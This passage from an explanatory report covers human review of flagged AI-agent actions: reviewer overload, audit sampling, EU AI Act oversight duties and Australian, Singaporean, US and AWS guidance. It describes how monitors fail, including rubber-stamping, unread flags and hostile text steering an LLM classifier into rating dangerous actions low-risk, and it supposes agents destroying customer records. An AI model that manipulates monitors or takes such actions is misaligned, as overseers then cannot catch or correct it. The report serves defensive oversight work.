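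When flags exceed capacity, each audit leaves one more flag unread. In the overloaded example, where agents take 300,000 actions a day and reviewers read the highest-scoring flags first, the flags displaced by audits come from the lower-scoring half, about 0.7% of which are harmful. If unread actions run, 48 audits a day would let through roughly one more harmful action every three days. At that rate, 440 audits would be hard to justify, but stopping audits entirely would leave the company unable to notice a failure like the one above, just as its agents were taking on more work.

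If the overload is temporary, the company can avoid most of this problem by still drawing the random sample every day, storing the transcripts, and having reviewers read them once the number of flags falls. Reviewers would discover a failure later, but the sample would still include the busiest days.

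## What laws and technical guidance ask of human reviewers

Whether a company must staff its review team adequately, or check that reviewers catch problems, depends on where it operates and what its agents do. The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. Australia, Singapore and the United States have so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance for agents, and cloud companies publish their own guidance. These documents show what governments and vendors expect, but they are not evidence that the measures work.

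### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI that is a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that fixes software bugs usually wouldn't.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The provider would have to work out in advance what a safe state is for an agent halfway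 through moving a database.

The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers resist it. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, though in Li and colleagues' experiment only 8.6% of people who saw a basic disclaimer noticed anything wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

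Neither article sets a maximum workload, a minimum time for each case or a deadline for responding to an alert. Article 14 sets a staffing number only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A second check doubles the review work, so a team that can't grow has to handle fewer cases or spend less time on each.

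The wording still allows a regulator to argue that nobody is "effectively" overseeing a system if a third of its flags go unread. It also allows the deployer to answer that staffing is its own decision, because Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. For some of those products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 if other EU laws give equal protection.

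A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so an agent's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The same regulation weakened a training duty that covers AI systems of every risk level. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

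Regulators will also need a way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The overloaded team in the running example could pass a checklist because it has two trained reviewers, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. An experiment at its normal workload would show that at least 37% of flags go unread. Some companies don't yet have even a checklist. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

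### A limit on each reviewer's load

The most direct advice on workload comes from Australia. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the source of the load limit mentioned earlier, tells organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. If the workload exceeds that maximum, the system "must" slow or pause agents or add reviewers.

That "must" applies only to organisations that choose to adopt the control. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the country's industry department, and it appeared in August 2026 under the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. The framework doesn't prescribe specific controls, and under its disclaimer, publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

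The framework's measures for detecting overload include the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, approvals per hour, the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change an action) and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Tracking several of these is worthwhile because careless reviewers score well on some of them. Suppose there are two teams of two reviewers, and each team receives 63.6 flagged actions an hour, of which 1.8% are harmful. One team reads carefully in order of arrival and refuses only harmful actions, while the other approves everything.

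| Measure | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unread flag after eight hours | about 3 hours | near zero |
| Decisions an hour | 40 | 63.6 |
| Time spent on each flag | 3 minutes | a few seconds |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 0% |
| Seeded errors caught | most of those it reads | none |

A manager who watched only the queue would think the careless team was coping better. The two teams' override rates barely differ, because even perfect reviewers would approve more than 98% of these flags. Time per flag shows the problem immediately, although reviewers could learn to leave a flag open before approving it. Seeded errors are harder for reviewers to game.

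The framework leaves the size of the limit to each organisation. In the running example, a reviewer can handle 20 flags an hour, so a limit of 15 per reviewer would cap utilisation at 75%. With two reviewers working at that limit, about one flag in eight would wait more than ten minutes. To stay within the limit at 63.6 flags an hour, the company would need five reviewers, or would have to keep two and slow its agents to less than half speed.

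An organisation can slow or pause only the agents it controls. The load limit appears among the controls for organisations that run every agent in the system. If a supplier's or customer's agents send the flagged requests, reviewers may be able to refuse those requests but not reduce how many arrive.

Two further suggestions address gaps in the experimental evidence. One is to have people judge past cases with plenty of time and compare the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. This would help separate the effect of workload from a lack of skill. The other is to leave some decisions to people so they stay in practice. That could slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about, but it would also use up review time.

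### Singapore, the United States and Amazon

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its framework for agents in January 2026, which SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes as a set of guidelines. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with approval requests kept short and clear. For high-risk actions, organizations can also require reviewers to justify their decisions in writing. Writing a justification might make reviewers think harder, but an extra minute on each of the overloaded team's more than 1,500 daily flags would add over 25 hours of work a day.

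IMDA advises companies to audit human review by tracking override rates and response times, and by looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. It treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate can also be low because most flags are wrong, as the example above shows. An audit should therefore compare the override rate with the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

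The framework also recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, much like the refusal rule in Besanson's SARC. But a supervisor with 200 unread flags is still reachable, and IMDA's guidance on human oversight has no equivalent of the Australian load limit. A company following it would have to decide for itself when a busy reviewer counts as unreachable.

American work on agents has focused on security and identity. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative covering industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that a related request for public comment also covered human supervision and escalation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series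 on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Reliable identities would help reviewers pause every agent with the same fault, but would not give reviewers more time.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed topics, but the only outline it offers is for predictive AI. (US agencies must now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

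The US guidance closest to reviewers' work is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and shutting down undesired activity. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, and it concerns serious incidents more than a daily queue of flags.

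Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more operational detail, though its advice also promotes its own products. Of the three tiers described earlier (autonomous, notify and approve), the notify tier can easily become oversight in name only. If 1% of the running example's 100,000 daily actions triggered a notice, just reading them at 30 seconds each would take one operator more than eight hours a day.

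AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people asked to approve every action will rubber-stamp them. It advises using fixed rules to sort actions into tiers, because hostile text could persuade a language model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to judge actions, but reduces this danger by hiding tool results from it. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they can't easily be written to detect whether a user agreed to a particular deletion.

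AWS also accepts standing permissions for routine operations, as long as each covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. It says companies should never approve a whole class of operations without limits, which is what many Claude Code users had done with their broad rules. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can require fresh approval for a command that looks suspicious, even when an earlier permission covers it.

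When nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends a safe default, typically blocking the action. AWS also tells companies to monitor queue length and adjust the tiers if reviewers seem tired. Like raising a flag threshold, moving actions out of the approval tier gives reviewers more time for the remaining actions, but they no longer check the ones that moved.

### Reviewers with authority but no time

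Much of this guidance relies on people who have the training and authority to intervene. Supporters of this approach argue that an alert sent to nobody in particular may go unanswered, and that a reviewer who must ask a manager before stopping an agent may act too late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore calls for an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. They argue that without such a registry, courts will struggle to decide who is liable for the harm agents cause.

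Critics reply that a person without time to judge mainly takes the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes although automation had shaped what they could see and do.

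An overloaded flag queue could easily produce the same result. In the overloaded example, about 10 of the 27 harmful actions flagged each day go unread. If one of them runs and destroys a customer's records, the company can show that a trained reviewer had the power to stop it. An investigator might never learn that the two reviewers received more than 1,500 flags that day.

Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight therefore makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

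The best reply to Elish is that a company can name someone other than the reviewer as the responsible person. The manager who sets staffing levels and flag thresholds is often a better choice, and the company itself can also be held responsible because it is a legal person. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate a customer. Supporters can also answer Green that poor oversight is a reason to improve it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a better display raised the share of unsafe actions people refused from 45% to 76%.

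Critics can accept both points and still object that liability comes after the harm, and that paying for occasional damage may cost a company less than hiring enough reviewers. They can also insist that any improvement be shown at reviewers' actual workload.

The critics who say authority isn't enough have the stronger case. The testers in Anthropic's study had the power to stop every dangerous command they saw, but they stopped only 13.6%. Overloaded reviewers can still help, though. In the overloaded example, two reviewers who judge correctly but can't keep up stop about 17 of the day's 30 harmful actions. Without them, all 30 would go through unless something else stopped them.

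A small addition to review logs would also make unfair blame less likely. AWS recommends logging each reviewer's identity and reasons, and the time of the decision. If the log included how many flags were waiting and how long the reviewer had for each, an investigator could tell a careless reviewer from one who never had a chance to look.
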